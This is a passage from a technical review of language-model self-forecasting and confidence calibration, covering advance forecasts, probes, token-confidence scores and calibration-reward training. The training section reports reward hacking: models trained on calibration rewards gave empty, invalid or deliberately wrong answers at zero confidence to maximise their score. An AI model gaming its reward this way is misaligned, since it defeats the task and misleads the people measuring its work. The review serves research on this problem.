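In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 if the model's program succeeded and cost $1 if it failed, and the tasks were chosen so that a model could do half of them. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after the model had seen its own failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. But its stated forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate, a difference Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its decisions and made almost nothing.

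Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, first asked two newer models for the probability that they would solve a problem, and told them not to solve it yet. In a separate step, the models answered the problem and gave their confidence in the answer.

| | AUROC before → after answering | ECE before → after answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 → 0.751 | 0.381 → 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.679 → 0.690 | 0.483 → 0.286 |
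| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.500 → 0.791 | 0.188 → 0.108 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.767 → 0.695 | 0.341 → 0.472 |

In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 couldn't tell beforehand which problems it would solve, but it judged its finished answers fairly well. On logic puzzles, its calibration got worse after it answered. For GPT-5.4, answering improved calibration but made little difference to the ranking. Also, instructing a model not to solve the problem can't prevent it from working out a short calculation before it writes the first token of its forecast.

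*LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better ranking on competition mathematics for gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B. The AUROC was 0.859 for the model's advance forecasts and 0.885 for its confidence after answering. These figures are only roughly comparable because the first comes from 329 problems and the second from 4,151. Since gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, it may also have partly solved some problems before giving a forecast.

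Yang and colleagues used the forecasts to decide how much work the model should do on each problem. The model answered directly if its forecast was at least 70%, and otherwise repeatedly corrected its own work, which took more tokens. This approach solved 78.0% of the test problems, using 45,000 tokens per problem on average. Self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, so the forecasts saved only about 5% of the tokens. Forecasts that rank problems well may still save few tokens if self-correction is worth using on most problems.

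Longer programming tasks are harder to forecast. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where an AI agent has to change several files in a large codebase. Before each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not edit or run it.

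The models' advance forecasts had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's forecasts averaged a 99% chance of success, but it completed only 22% of the tasks. All three models' forecasts were on the same side of 50% for 87 tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

For all three models, an agent that reviewed the finished patch did slightly worse at ranking than the one that forecast beforehand, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer can become overconfident when a patch looks plausible. In one case, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the fix required an exact name that it couldn't look up. The reviewer saw a patch that seemed sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

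### One hundred open conjectures

The problems so far had known answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested forecasts on open problems in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures, half little known and half somewhat better known, that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. The model gave each one a probability between 0.50 and 0.99.

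It completed the list on August 12, 2026, and worked on the problems until September 1. It could search the literature, run calculations and use several copies of itself to do and review the research. The researchers had every claimed solution translated into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

An audit removed 13 of the 100 problems. Eight had already been solved before the forecasts, two of them by the model itself while it prepared the list. Three didn't state a clear true-or-false question. In the other two, the model had found a gap in the wording. One was a conjecture about the solutions of an equation with a parameter $a$, and its wording allowed $a = 0$, which makes the equation true of every function. The model's counterexample was correct for the question as written but didn't answer the one the mathematicians had meant to ask.

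That left 87 problems. The forecasts averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved 9, a rate of 0.103.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

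The forecasts were too high in every band, and the expected calibration error was 0.513. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a promising simplification for a proof. It gave its only 90% forecast to a conjecture that it then reduced to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove.

The Brier score was 0.351. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and someone who knew the success rate in advance and gave 0.103 every time would have scored $0.103 \times 0.897 \approx 0.093$. Most of the model's score comes from one error, the average gap between forecast and outcome:

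$$0.351 \approx 0.513^2 + 0.088.$$

Subtracting 0.513 from every forecast would lower the Brier score to about 0.088, only slightly better than the constant forecast's 0.093. The differences between forecasts therefore added little once their average was corrected.

The AUROC was 0.714, which suggests that the forecasts were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70. But there were only nine successes, and they weren't independent. The model used one argument to solve two related problems and another approach to solve three, so the nine solutions amount to about six separate successes. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for groups of related problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the chance value of 0.5.

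The effort spent on each problem also varied, and the study doesn't specify how. If problems with high forecasts got more attention, the model might have solved more of them for that reason.

The count of nine is somewhat uncertain, and a lower count would make the forecasts look even worse. Many of the Lean proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain, so they check the main argument but not everything it relies on. Khaitan and colleagues also say that a more systematic literature search is needed to rule out earlier solutions.

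### What the choice of problems does to the result

The model chose these problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more. Selecting problems this way can make a forecaster look overconfident even if its forecasts are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proved a similar result about decisions. The option chosen for its highest estimated value turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if the estimates are unbiased, because a high estimate is more likely to contain an upward error.

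Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 1,200 open conjectures. Its forecasts are so noisy that it gives 60% to 200 of them, chosen at random, and 0% to the other 1,000. The average forecast is 10%, which is exactly right. But if the model lists only the conjectures it rates at 50% or more, it lists those 200, with an average forecast of 60%, and will solve about 20 of them. The study's result was almost the same.

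Less extreme noise can have the same effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out an example with normally distributed errors, and the same calculation applies here. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the cut-off is $z$ standard deviations above the true chance, the forecasts that pass are too high on average by

$$\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)},$$

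where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi$ is the share of the curve below $z$. With a true chance of 0.103 and a cut-off of 0.5, errors with a standard deviation of 0.27 would give an average forecast of about 0.62. Only about 7% of candidates would pass, so the model would have had to consider roughly 1,400 conjectures to find 100. That seems like a lot, and selection is probably only part of the explanation.

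Models were also overconfident in two studies that didn't let them choose their tasks. Barkan and colleagues used a whole benchmark, and Kaddour and colleagues used a random sample. In the study that requested exactly 100 problems, almost a quarter of the forecasts were exactly 0.50, the lowest value allowed, and the model may also have raised some of these to fill the list.

Selection can't excuse the forecasts as probabilities, though. Being right on average is a weaker property than being calibrated. Let $p$ be the forecast and let $y$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If a forecaster is calibrated, then

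$$E[y \mid p \ge 0.5] = E[p \mid p \ge 0.5],$$

because the success rate matches the forecast at every value of $p$, including all those above the cut-off. Discarding the problems with low forecasts makes no difference. The noisy forecaster in the example isn't calibrated, since the problems it rates at 60% have only a 10% chance. A mathematician who hears "60%" from it and spends a month on the problem will be misled, whatever the average over all 1,200 conjectures.

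So the study is good evidence that this model's forecasts between 50% and 90% are much too high for problems it picks itself. It doesn't show whether the model would overestimate its chances on conjectures picked by others. To find out, researchers could choose the problems themselves and record every forecast, including those near zero. They could also ask the model for new forecasts on the same 87 problems in a fresh session with no lower limit. If random errors caused the gap, the new forecasts should be much lower on average. Selection might also have made the model's ranking look worse than it is, because problems that all seem promising are usually harder to rank than a mix of promising and hopeless ones.

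### A forecast needs a budget

A forecast of whether a model will solve a problem must specify the model's budget, and *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) shows how much that budget matters. The benchmark, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, most of which have probably received little attention. A model can succeed by either proving or disproving a conjecture, and Lean checks the result. The model could therefore be confident that it will settle a conjecture without having any idea whether the conjecture is true.

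With a limit of $50 per conjecture, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, settled 147 of the 492, or 30%. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random subset of 100. These figures come from different models, so Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Adamczewski ran at both limits, is a better comparison. It settled 22% of the full set at $50 and 29% of the subset at $200. If it had given every conjecture a 25% chance without mentioning a budget, the forecast would have been too high for the $50 limit and too low for the $200 limit.

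A gap of 7 points could partly be chance with only 100 conjectures in the subset. But Adamczewski also tracked how much each model had spent when it settled each conjecture, and found that the share settled rose by roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. If $s(b)$ is the share settled with a budget of $b$ dollars, then

$$s(b) \approx s(50) + 0.1\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{b}{50}\right).$$

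Quadrupling the budget adds about 6 points, close to the 7 points for Gemini. For Claude Opus 4.8, the formula gives about 20% at $5, 30% at $50 and, if the trend continues, 40% at $500. There was no sign of a plateau at $200. The figures are approximate, partly because the models knew their budgets and may have worked differently under another limit.

The formula describes an average over many conjectures. For a single conjecture, extra money might make a large difference or none, and the model would have to predict which. *OEIS Open* measured only success, but researchers could use the same set-up to ask a model to estimate its chance of success at several budgets, then check each estimate against the results.

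In the study of 100 conjectures, the forecasting question mentioned one or two focused sessions, but the attempts ran over almost three weeks with no fixed limit per problem. If the model failed to solve a problem after more than two sessions, its forecast was too optimistic even with the extra time, but a failure after less than two sessions was not a fair test of the forecast.

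## How does confidence change while the reasoning is under way?

Once a model has started reasoning, the chance that the answer it would give now is right can differ from the chance that its finished answer will be right. Suppose a model multiplying 8,347 by 6,129 has written that 8,347 × 6,000 = 50,082,000 and still has to add 8,347 × 129. It might have a 60% chance of being right if it had to answer now and a 95% chance if it could continue.

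### Looking inside an unfinished chain

The most direct way to measure confidence partway through reasoning is to interrupt the model. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut a chain of reasoning after each sentence, inserted the marker that ends thinking, and made the model answer at once. This gives a sequence of answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer without any reasoning.

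Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. It almost never changed its answer when choosing a software tool, but it did so on about half of the multiple-choice questions. Its answer also flipped momentarily about three times per reasoning chain on multiple-choice and numerical questions, so the researchers ignored a new answer until it had lasted several steps.

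Datta and colleagues suggest that the text after the answer last changes may be explanation rather than reasoning. A successful check leaves the answer unchanged but should still raise confidence, so a stable answer doesn't show that the reasoning has ended. Stopping early by simple rules saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2%, so the later text improved accuracy slightly.

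Probes offer a second method. Researchers train them on activations from unfinished chains, usually to predict whether the final answer will be right.

The third method tracks token probabilities. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, divide a response into steps and average the probabilities of the tokens in each one:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{L_j}\sum_{k=1}^{L_j} P(\text{token } k \text{ of step } j \mid \text{everything before it}),$$

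where $L_j$ is the number of tokens in step $j$. Averaging avoids the problem that long responses have tiny total probabilities, but it can bury an important doubt. If a step has 19 tokens at 0.99 and one crucial digit at 0.5, its average is still about 0.97. Mao and colleagues therefore searched for patterns over time, such as confidence staying above some level for a stretch of steps. The patterns that marked wrong responses were similar across four sets of reasoning tasks, while those that marked right ones varied more.

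In a small pilot on GSM8K, *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that confidence based on token probabilities was poorly calibrated at the first step and that calibration worsened at later steps. Average confidence hardly changed from step to step, while accuracy varied. The study compared confidence at every step with whether the final answer was correct, so the early figures show how well confidence predicted a correct final answer, not whether each step was correct.

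Researchers can also follow the probability of the answer that the model eventually gives. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) did this for a model that reads images, using a set of visual mathematics questions, and found that this probability rose at a similar rate whether the answer was right or wrong. Some of the rise is unavoidable, because the researchers chose which answer to track after the reasoning had finished. If a model starts with ten candidates at 10% each and ends up certain of one, that answer's probability has risen by 90 percentage points. This can happen even if the model obeys the martingale property, under which no fixed candidate's probability should drift predictably. The similarity between right and wrong answers is more worrying, because it means the size of the rise could not be used to detect errors.

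### How early can a probe predict success?

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two small models to predict whether the final answer would be right, using points from 0% to 100% of the way through the tokens in each chain of thought. They used three sets of mathematics problems, each balanced so that the model was right on half, which makes 50% the chance level. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, to make the same predictions from the words alone.

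| Accuracy before the chain → at its end | Probe on activations | BERT on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, algebra | 60.0% → 69.4% | 53.5% → 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, olympiad problems | 76.4% → 75.9% | 69.1% → 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school exams | 69.1% → 70.9% | 66.2% → 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B, algebra | 64.7% → 80.2% | 60.1% → 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B, olympiad problems | 71.8% → 75.9% | 68.8% → 69.6% |
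| Mistral 7B, school exams | 67.1% → 71.4% | 65.5% → 68.5% |

The probes beat BERT in every row, so the activations held information that BERT couldn't get from the text. But on most of the sets, reading the whole chain improved the probe by only a few points. The probe was still wrong on 20% to 30% of finished solutions, so it wasn't checking the arithmetic, even though the complete solution was available by then. It seems to rely mostly on what was visible at the start, including how hard the problem looks.

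David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, got a similar result with Qwen3-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84. Predictions from next-token uncertainty and length together never exceeded an AUROC of 0.59.

Four tokens are rarely enough to begin a solution, so difficulty is an obvious explanation. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Someone who knew only which group each problem came from would find that 72.6% of the successes were easy and 82.0% of the failures were hard, which gives an AUROC of

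$$0.726 \times 0.820 + \tfrac12\,(0.726 \times 0.180 + 0.274 \times 0.820) \approx 0.77.$$

Most of the increase in AUROC from 0.5 to 0.84 requires no information about the model's reasoning. The probe did detect more than whether a problem was in the easy or the hard group, since its AUROC was 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones. But problems also vary in difficulty within each group, so these scores may partly reflect difficulty too.

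Both studies also stopped their models at 512 tokens. In David's, 566 of the 1,500 chains were still running at that point, and some of the recorded failures may be chains that were cut off before they finished. If so, a probe could score well by predicting which chains would be long. The limit can matter a lot. In a later study of a small reasoning model on GSM8K, 60.6% of answers counted as correct under a limit of 224 tokens. Under a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers the model completed were correct.

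### What remains when the question is the same

That later study, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Most of the tests used synthetic logic puzzles, where the task is to judge from a few facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

In an earlier test, Kirin probed the activations just before the line that gives the final answer. An audit showed that 56% of the answers to one set of puzzles already contained the correct conclusion by that line, so the probe might have been checking a conclusion rather than predicting one. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

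Kirin then used 1,164 new puzzles to test how much of this was due to difficulty. The comparison now included six facts about each puzzle, such as the length of the prompt and the number of rule applications the proof needs.

| Information used after 48 tokens | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and facts about the puzzle | 0.681 |
| Activations | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

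Once the comparison includes the facts about the puzzle, the activations add only about 0.05. The 95% interval for this gain is −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain could be zero. The test is slightly unfair to the probe because one of the six facts was which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new puzzle.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question is a cleaner way to control for difficulty. Afzal and colleagues and David couldn't do this because they generated only one chain per problem. Kirin sampled four chains per problem, and the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs from puzzles it was not trained on. So it was detecting something about how that particular attempt was going.

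The probe may have been detecting haste. In 78% of the pairs in the full set, the wrong answer reached its conclusion before the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others, which is about chance. Simple classifiers given the same 48 tokens of text did about as well as the probe, so the result isn't a sign of hidden self-knowledge. It also hasn't carried over to other settings. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on GSM8K and 57% on a related version of the model, neither of which is clearly different from chance.

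### A confidence score that measures length

Token confidence also has a practical use in majority votes over many chains. A method called DeepConf tries to improve the vote by dropping chains in which the model seemed unsure. It scores each token by

$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_t^{(j)},$$

where $p_t^{(1)}, \dots, p_t^{(k)}$ are the probabilities of the $k$ likeliest tokens. The score is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, and two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.69. DeepConf averages these scores over every stretch of 2,048 tokens and rates the chain by its lowest average.

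*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this rating on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, sampling 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems. It compared right chains only with wrong chains for the same problem.

| AUROC within a problem | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain ranked first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
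| The same, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring short chains worked at least as well as using the confidence score. Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance.

The use of a minimum causes this. The chance of rolling at least one 1 on a die is 31% in two rolls and 84% in ten, so the lowest roll depends mainly on the number of rolls. If token scores varied independently, averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly cancel this effect, because it would shrink the random variation by a factor of about 45. But token confidence drifts slowly, and averaging does not remove the drift. To confirm this, Mallappa compared the lowest average in the first 2,048 tokens of long chains with the lowest in the first 6,144. On MATH500, the lowest average fell by 0.74 over the longer stretch. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens'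 scores within each chain, which keeps the values but destroys the drift.

A chain's length is still evidence about whether its answer is right, and a user could rank chains by length without reading any probabilities, but length is not the moment-to-moment confidence that the score is meant to measure. The direction of the effect may also depend on the task, since short chains were more often right in Mallappa's test, whereas attempts that reached a conclusion early in Kirin's puzzles were more often wrong. Mallappa's test covers one small model, and only 31 MATH500 problems had both right and wrong chains, so it does not show whether DeepConf works better on the larger models for which its developers reported gains.

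### Can a model talk itself into an answer?

Longer reasoning could make a model more confident without making it more accurate. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) gives a proof sketch of how this might happen. The model first draws a hypothesis, then writes reasoning tokens that depend on it. The sketch assumes that stated confidence increases with the share of tokens so far that support the hypothesis, and that each new token is at least as likely to support it as the one before. Confidence therefore tends to rise. In the sketch, the final answer is always the first hypothesis, so accuracy stays fixed. If first hypotheses are right half the time and confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, overconfidence grows from 0.1 to 0.4.

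The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the model never revises its first hypothesis, so it doesn't cover chains in which the model tries an answer, reaches a contradiction and starts again. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can do this. Datta and colleagues found answer changes on 32% of questions, so it isn't rare. The rise in confidence is also partly assumed. If each token had the same 80% chance of supporting $h_0$, the expected share of supporting tokens would be 80% regardless of the chain's length.

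When a model can revise, greater confidence in an unrevised answer may be justified. Suppose that half of a model's first hypotheses are right, that further reasoning catches a wrong one with probability $q$, and that it never rejects a right one. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{not revised}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-q)} = \frac{1}{2-q}.$$

With $q = 0.8$, an answer that survives is right 83% of the time. With $q = 0$, as in the proof sketch, it is right 50% of the time however long the model reasons. So confidence should rise only if the extra reasoning could have exposed a mistake.

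Hiremath and Hiremath also tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions. One asks how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 each night. The frog reaches the top on day 8, before it can slip back, but the tempting answer is 10. Four prompts asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the table, average confidence is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap.

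| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 |

These figures mostly contradict the paper's title. Confidence was already very high without reasoning and rose by only 3 points with the most reasoning, while accuracy rose by 28 points, so overconfidence halved. Only the change from two or three sentences to step-by-step work fits the theory, because accuracy fell by 8 points and confidence rose slightly. With 40 to 50 usable responses at each level, an 8-point drop could easily be due to chance.

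The paper rests its main claim on expected calibration error, which it puts at 0.044 without reasoning and 0.104 with two or three sentences. These numbers can't come from the same answers as the gaps. The ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr| \;\ge\; \bigl|\overline{\mathrm{conf}}-\overline{\mathrm{acc}}\bigr|.$$

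An overall gap of 0.493 means the ECE must be at least 0.493. Only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence, and Hiremath and Hiremath note that a model may be less likely to give a number when it is unsure.

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) give better evidence that long reasoning can do harm. They took 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists label their findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked models to guess the hidden labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 41.7% right without thinking and 45.0% with a small thinking budget, a gain of ten statements. With 768 tokens it got only 35.7%, and with the maximum of 24,576 it was back to 41.7%. Its ratings also rose further above the experts', from an average of 6% too high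 without thinking to 21.3% with 384 tokens. On a second set, about whether various substances cause cancer, the excess rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

"Confidence" here is the level that the model attributes to the experts, so the model could be quite unsure of its own guess when it picks "very high". The question also falls outside logical uncertainty, because no calculation can settle which label a panel of scientists chose. In the formula above, $q$ is therefore close to zero, and more thinking mainly produces more arguments. Web search did help the same model, which got 88.3% right with it, although the reports are public and the model may sometimes have found the hidden label itself.

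### When more reasoning improves calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports the opposite trend, with reasoning models becoming better calibrated as the chain went on. They were also better calibrated than ordinary models. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory thinking. Kale's measurements for mathematics in the previous section are consistent with this trend, since both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were better calibrated after answering than before.

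This is partly because reasoning can settle a mathematical question. A model that stays equally sure but is right more often will look better calibrated, as largely happened with the trick questions. Kale's AUROC figures suggest that Claude also got much better at recognising its mistakes in mathematics, and GPT-5.4 slightly better.

Decisive calculation can't be the whole explanation, though. The examples of slow thinking came from TriviaQA, where a model either remembers a fact or doesn't, and Claude's calibration on logic puzzles got worse after it answered. Perhaps reasoning that considers several possible answers gives the model visible grounds for doubt, which it can then report. But that wouldn't happen everywhere. On questions about future events, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a model stated almost the same confidence with or without its reasoning, and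 that its immediate answer matched its usual one on 67% of questions.

### Confidence in finished answers on very hard questions

One of the best-known tests of a model's confidence in its finished answers is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which has 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of fields, from mathematics to the humanities. Its developers asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, then calculated a root-mean-square calibration error:

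$$\sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

This measure is like the ECE but gives more weight to large gaps. At the exam's release in January 2025, every model tested had low accuracy and a high calibration error. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues reported that most models still had calibration errors above 70%.

Like the ECE, this measure can fall as models become more accurate, even if their confidence is no more informative. Such a large error also limits how accurate an overconfident model can be. If a model is overconfident in a group of answers with accuracy $a$, the gap between its confidence and accuracy is at most $1-a$, and so is the square of that gap. With an error above 0.7, the squared gaps average more than 0.49, so the model must be wrong on more than 49% of the questions. The 2025 figures therefore can't describe an overconfident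 model that now gets most of the exam right.

Kalai and colleagues add that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. If a model always states 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when all its answers are wrong and 100% when they are all right.

Results from 2026 on other tests show that overconfidence has shrunk for some models but not disappeared. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on ordinary questions and slightly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models using Brier scores. Five scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Overconfidence was most severe on spatial questions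 and on looking up words. In mathematics, nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated, but those questions were easy for them, and confident models look well calibrated on easy questions.

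## Can training make a model's stated confidence accurate?

Post-training that rewards only correct answers tends to make models overconfident. Developers can also reward the model for stating an accurate probability, but the simplest such reward can teach it to answer wrongly on purpose.

### Why squared error favours truthful probabilities

Suppose a model's answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the model states a confidence $p$. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the reward is $-(p-c)^2$, its expected value is

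$$-E[(p-c)^2] = -q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2 = -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q).$$

Only the term $-(p-q)^2$ depends on the stated confidence, and it is highest when $p = q$, which means the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average score of −0.24, and stating 100% gives −0.4.

In training, $q$ is effectively the share of right answers among all the cases that the model can't distinguish. If a model can distinguish answers only by subject, it gets the highest average reward by stating its average accuracy in each subject.

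The term $-q(1-q)$ causes the problem because it is zero when $q = 0$, so a model can get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on this reward alone in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score and ECE.

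They prevent this by adding 1 point for a correct answer. If the model states its confidence truthfully, the expected total is then

$$q - q(1-q) = q^2,$$

which rises with $q$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A smaller bonus might not be enough. With half a point, an answer with a 30% chance would earn 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06, and a deliberately wrong one would still earn 0.

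Log loss also favours truthful probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit, so no fixed bonus for a correct answer can guarantee that an honest attempt scores higher than a deliberately wrong answer. With a bonus of 1 point, the deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever $q$ is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game that allowed an invalid answer. The model trained with log loss gave the invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right, while the one trained with squared error got 34.4% right. On ordinary questions, training with log loss didn't cause this failure.

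### Rewarding confidence after the answer

Damani and colleagues used their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), to train a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reason, answer, analyze what might be wrong, and then state its confidence. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

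| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. But in mathematics, a separate classifier applied to the correctness-only model's solutions ranked them better than RLCR ranked its own, with an AUROC of 0.78 and the same ECE as RLCR. The classifier was another model with 7 billion parameters, so using it roughly doubles the hardware needed. RLCR also improved calibration less on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

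Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### One attempt or many

Other methods have the model state its confidence at a different point or train that confidence toward a different target. Four published in 2026 are COREA (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*), DCPO (Ma, Wen and colleagues, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*), CoCA (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Confidence Before Answering*), and a method developed at Cohere Labs (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, *CALIBER*). The table gives each method's target for the stated confidence when a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed.

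| Method | When the model states its confidence | Target for a successful attempt | Target for a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | After answering | 1 | 0 |
| COREA | After answering | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DCPO, with equal weights | After answering | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| CoCA | Before reasoning | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CALIBER, advance forecast | Before reasoning | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CALIBER, answer confidence | After answering | 1 | 0 |

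For a forecast made before the attempt, training on individual outcomes and training on the success rate push the model toward the same answer. The model has the same information before each of the eight attempts, so pushing two forecasts toward 1 and six toward 0 pushes them, on average, toward 0.25. Using the success rate directly only removes noise.

For answer confidence, the target determines whether the model is rewarded for checking its work. Suppose four of the eight attempts end in a visible contradiction, and all four are wrong. A model that states 0 for those and 0.5 for the other four has a mean squared error of 0.125 against the individual outcomes, compared with 0.1875 if it states 0.25 every time. But COREA's target is 0.25 for every attempt, so stating 0 and 0.5 raises the error against that target from 0 to 0.0625, and the model loses reward for using the contradictions to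 set its confidence.

COREA also uses the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared one. That is reasonable for a success rate but would fail for individual outcomes, because the expected distance is

$$E|p-c| = q + p(1-2q).$$

This is lowest at $p=0$ whenever $q$ is below one half, so a model with a 25% chance of being right would do best to state 0.

Zhang and colleagues used the trained confidence to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. On unfamiliar mathematics sets, this cost 21.5% less than always using the larger model and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. A small model trained only for correctness was so overconfident that it passed on too few questions, and accuracy fell by 7 points.

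### Does calibration cost accuracy?

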